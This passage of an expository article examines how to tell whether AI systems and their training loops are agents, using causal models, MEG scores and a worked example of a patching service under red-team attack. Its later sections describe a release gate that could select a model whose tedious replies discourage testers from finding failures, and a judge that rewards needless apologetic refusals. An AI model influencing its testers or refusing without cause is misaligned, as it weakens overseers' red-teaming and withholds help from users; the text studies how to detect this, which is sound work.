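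If a critic of this kind replaced the trials in the outcome-selecting loop, it would learn to rate a patch against *a* at 0.74 and one against *b* at 0.26, and the actor would install the patch against *a*. If p then fell to 0.1 while the ratings were held fixed, the actor would stay with *a*, because only the ratings affect its score. If the critic were free to learn, its ratings would swap and the actor would move to *b*. So the critic responds to what patches do, while the actor responds only to the critic. Each has its own terminal edge, so the algorithm finds two agents.

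If an observer leaves out the ratings and both scores, the model contains only the action, its effect and the reward. It then has one agent, which picks actions for their reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both this description and the more detailed one as accurate.

They reject a third description, which includes the ratings but treats only the critic as a decision-maker. It wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the real reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had used this case to question whether causal diagrams reliably show a system's incentives. Several sets of variables can therefore be legitimate even though some models are incorrect.

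Even for a simple object, the verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. In another of their examples, a blueprint determines how somebody builds a thermometer, and the thermometer's construction determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, or the goal if it omits the readings.

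MacDermott and colleagues also object that an observer can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without mechanism variables, but the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues finds an agent only when those variables are included. MEG does not need this distinction, though its score depends in other ways on the observer's choice of variables.

### Shared and opposed goals

The algorithm assigns decisions to agents according to which utilities the decisions respond to, so it cannot separate two agents that share a utility. In an *assistance game*, a human and a robot each act twice and get the same score, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot can learn about them only by watching the human. Because all four decisions respond to the same score, the algorithm assigns them to a single agent, even though a single agent would not need to infer preferences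 it already knew.

Kenton and colleagues believe the causal graph is right in this case and that the mistake comes from the step that sorts decisions into agents. They suggest adding a condition called *sufficient recall*, under which one agent's decision rules may not depend on each other in a circle.

We can work out from their rules what happens when an attacker and a defender have opposed goals, a case they did not study. In the worked example, D is the attack family the patch aims at, and U is 1 if the service blocks the attack. We now let the attacker choose T, the family of the attack, and score the defender by U and the attacker by 1 − U.

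If the observer includes both scores as separate variables, the algorithm finds two agents, because each decision responds only to its own score. Changing how the attacker earns points gives the defender no reason to act differently as long as the attacker's decision rule stays fixed, and the same is true in reverse.

If the observer leaves out the scores and keeps only U, the algorithm finds one agent. Kenton and colleagues note that when a utility is missing from the model, the variables that feed directly into it take its place. Here U feeds into both scores, so it replaces both. Reversing the rule for U, so that patches blocked only the family they did not match, would change both sides' choices. The algorithm merges the two sides because it records that both respond to U, but not that they push it in opposite directions.

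Treating the system as one merged agent leads to bad predictions. If that agent's goal were to have attacks blocked, it would send attacks from the family that the patch covers, and the service would block 90% every time. A real attacker picks the other family, and the rate falls to 10%. The observer can avoid this mistake by including both scores or by checking the direction of each response.

### Parts and wholes

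The same pair shows why two goal-directed parts need not form a goal-directed whole. Suppose the defender moves first and patches against the attack family now in use, then the attacker sees the patch and switches to the other family. Each gets the maximum MEG of 0.69 nats when judged separately on the goal "block attacks", because the unsigned score is the same for the worst choices as for the best.

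Judged together, the attacker and defender score zero for goal-directedness. The service blocks 90% of attacks after the defender's move and 10% after the attacker's. The average is 50%, which is what random choices would achieve. The formula allows only one rationality parameter β for the pair. A positive β predicts the defender's moves well and the attacker's badly, and a negative β does the reverse. The best compromise is β = 0, which predicts that both move at random.

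A system can also be an agent when its parts are not agents or do not share its goal. The full outcome-selecting loop meets the causal definition, but neither the frozen model nor the trainer inside it does. In the actor-critic system, the actor and the critic are both agents, but neither has the whole system's goal of a high real reward.

A safety argument therefore has to rest on tests of the system it is about. Evidence that no component pursues a dangerous goal does not rule out that the pipeline as a whole does, and the released model may not pursue a goal that the pipeline pursues.

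### Releases, goals and situations

Suppose a service blocks 26% of attacks in March and, after a new release, 74% in April. An observer who treats each release as a separate system sees two fixed models, neither of which adapted. Another observer, who treats the service as one system that persists through updates, sees it recover. Their records of every attack and patch may be identical, and they disagree only about whether the change between releases was something the system did.

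The choice of goal affects the score even when the observers agree about the system. Suppose half the users of an invitation service ask it to accept and half ask it to decline, and it always does as they ask. If the goal concerns only whether it accepts, the service's MEG is zero, because it accepts half the time and no preference for accepting or declining predicts which half. If the goal also depends on the request, the MEG is 0.69 nats per invitation. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that receives its goal as an instruction. Most commercial language models work this way, so a test that leaves out the request could badly underestimate their goal-directedness.

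The range of situations tested determines which systems the observer can tell apart. In the worked example, the frozen model and both loops would pass a test limited to normal operation. Adding changes in q rules out the frozen model, and adding changes in p rules out the log-following loop. If inverted labels are also added, only a loop whose staff notice the fault still passes.

### The argument that agency depends on a frame

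Abel and colleagues draw a general conclusion from choices like these. They argue that any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, their name for the set of choices an observer has to make. The argument has six steps:

1. A system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in light of that goal. They take these conditions largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde.
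2. The boundary depends on a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which an observer could count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
3. So does the source of action. A bird flaps its own wings, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. A causal model can draw this distinction only between the variables that somebody put in it.
4. So does having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a goal that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour. The observer needs some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple ones.
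5. So does adaptation. A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.
6. Agency combines these conditions, so it depends on the frame too.

Steps 2 to 5 fit the adaptation loop well, but step 6 has a problem. Abel and colleagues state some of their premises cautiously, saying that a condition varies in "many" systems or that there "exist cases" where it does, yet their conclusion covers every measurement of every system. The combined verdict may also vary less across frames than the individual conditions do. Suppose a stone counts as adaptive only in frames where it has no meaningful goal, and has a meaningful goal only in frames where it isn't adaptive. Both conditions vary with the frame, but the stone is not an agent in any frame. The argument does establish that an observer has to state the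 frame, but whether changing the frame would reverse the verdict has to be checked separately for each system.

The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics, where speed is also relative to an observer. Physicists have a rule for converting the speed one observer measures into the speed another would measure, but nobody has supplied one for agency. Abel and colleagues say they offer neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

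*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Behaviour alone may not distinguish a goal from a slightly narrower one, and they argue that looking inside the system also fails to identify the goal. Different systems can carry out the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be searching for cheese while representing only something yellow.

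They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Both linear and nonlinear classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that the goal was absent. A network's weights determine everything it does, so anyone could run it on examples from both tasks and probably see which one it solves. The information must then be in the weights, in a form that these classifiers could not detect. An adaptation loop is also an easier case, because its scoring rule is usually written in code.

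Rajcic and Søgaard are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful despite these problems, as long as people state the assumptions and use the measures where they fit. They recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, rather than trying to detect goals.

Ohmura and colleagues resist making agency depend on the observer's stance. In the account they prefer, *agent determinism*, the agent itself starts its actions through laws that exist only at the level of the whole system and influence its parts. "The gate ships whichever patch blocks more attacks" could be such a law, since it holds regardless of which server or employee applies it. But an observer has to choose a level of description before they can find the law, so this account still depends partly on the frame.

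### Replies to frame-dependence

Much of the conflict in the verdict table disappears once we specify which system each verdict is about. "The frozen model is not an agent" and "the full loop is an agent" describe different systems, so both can be true. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that the verdicts on the thermometer do not contradict each other because they concern different causal relationships. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and grant that a new boundary may simply pick out a new agent, but they answer that the other three conditions also depend on the frame.

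That answer is correct, and the log-following loop is an example. Even with its boundary fixed, the loop can meet one criterion for goal-directedness and fail another, because the criteria measure different properties. An observer can report separately whether the loop recovers after attackers change and whether it adapts to what patches do, and loses nothing by leaving out the word "agent".

The choice of frame is arbitrary in the sense that the system does not determine it, but the observer's purpose may. For example, someone who needs to know whether the service will still block attacks after the patching tool breaks has to test changes in p, whatever they think about agency in general.

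Some frames also predict better than others, so the choice between them is partly empirical. The frame that merges attacker and defender mispredicts every move the attacker makes. For actor-critic training, the single-agent model can predict which patch the system will settle on after learning, but not what happens if somebody tampers with the critic's ratings, because the model doesn't include those ratings.

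### Will the released service pursue goals?

For this question, the boundary should include the frozen model and any tools and memory it is using. The test should cover one session, or more if the memory persists across sessions. Knowing whether the loop that trained the model is an agent is not enough to answer the question.

The most useful criterion combines prediction with the causal test. The observer should check whether a goal predicts the service's choices when the request changes, and whether the service finds another way to reach that goal when its actions stop working. Arghal and colleagues measure ability first, because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the skill.

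Suppose a browser agent completes 90% of bookings, but only 30% when the usual button is broken and it has to use a link instead. If it uses the link successfully in 95% of tests when told to, the drop suggests that it was following a routine more than pursuing the booking. If it succeeds in only 30% of those tests, the drop is no evidence about its goals.

The observer should also test goals that nobody assigned, and the training loop is a good source of candidates. For instance, if the judge rewarded long, apologetic refusals, the released model may have learned to produce them even when they protect no one.

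### Will the loop select for influence over its testers?

Here the boundary has to include the release gate and exclude the testers. Without the gate, the observer would miss the step that selects versions. Krueger and colleagues likewise found that their learners rarely acted on hidden incentives until an outer loop began copying the successful learners. If the testers were inside the boundary, the loop's effect on them would count as internal rather than as an influence on the environment.

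The relevant criterion is causal and depends on whether the gate would choose differently if testers did not react. Suppose version 1 fails on 20% of attacks and version 2 on 30%, but version 2's replies are so tedious that testers send it half as many attacks.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gate installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers react | 20 failures in 100 attacks | 15 failures in 50 attacks | Version 2 |
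| Same 100 attacks for both | 20 failures | 30 failures | Version 1 |

A gate that counts failures would install the weaker version because that version discourages testers, who then find fewer failures. The gate always chooses the version with fewer failures, so a coherence test would not detect a problem. A developer can detect it by running the gate twice, once with testers who can react to the version they are testing and once with testers who cannot. If the gate's choice differs, someone has to examine what changed, because the difference could come from a harmful influence or from testers finding better attacks when they can react.

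The algorithm of Kenton and colleagues can miss this kind of influence. In one of their examples, the first agent's choice affects only the second agent's utility, while the second agent's choice affects both utilities. The first agent could still gain by adopting a rule that leads the second to change its behaviour. But the algorithm holds the second agent's rule fixed while it tests the first, so it does not identify the first agent's choice as a decision. Likewise, with the testers' rule held fixed, it would detect that the loop picks versions for their failure counts, but not that it picks them for their effect on testers.

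Replacing human testers with simulated ones may not solve the problem. Kenton and colleagues examine a similar proposal for content recommenders, in which the system is scored on a model's predictions of what users will click, so changing the users themselves would not raise its score. They note that developers usually build such a model from records of past users. If recommendations had affected those users differently, the model would make different predictions and the system would learn a different policy. A red-teaming loop has the same weakness if its developer keeps updating the simulated testers to match real ones. A version that discourages real testers would then make the simulated ones give up sooner, and the gate could again select for it.
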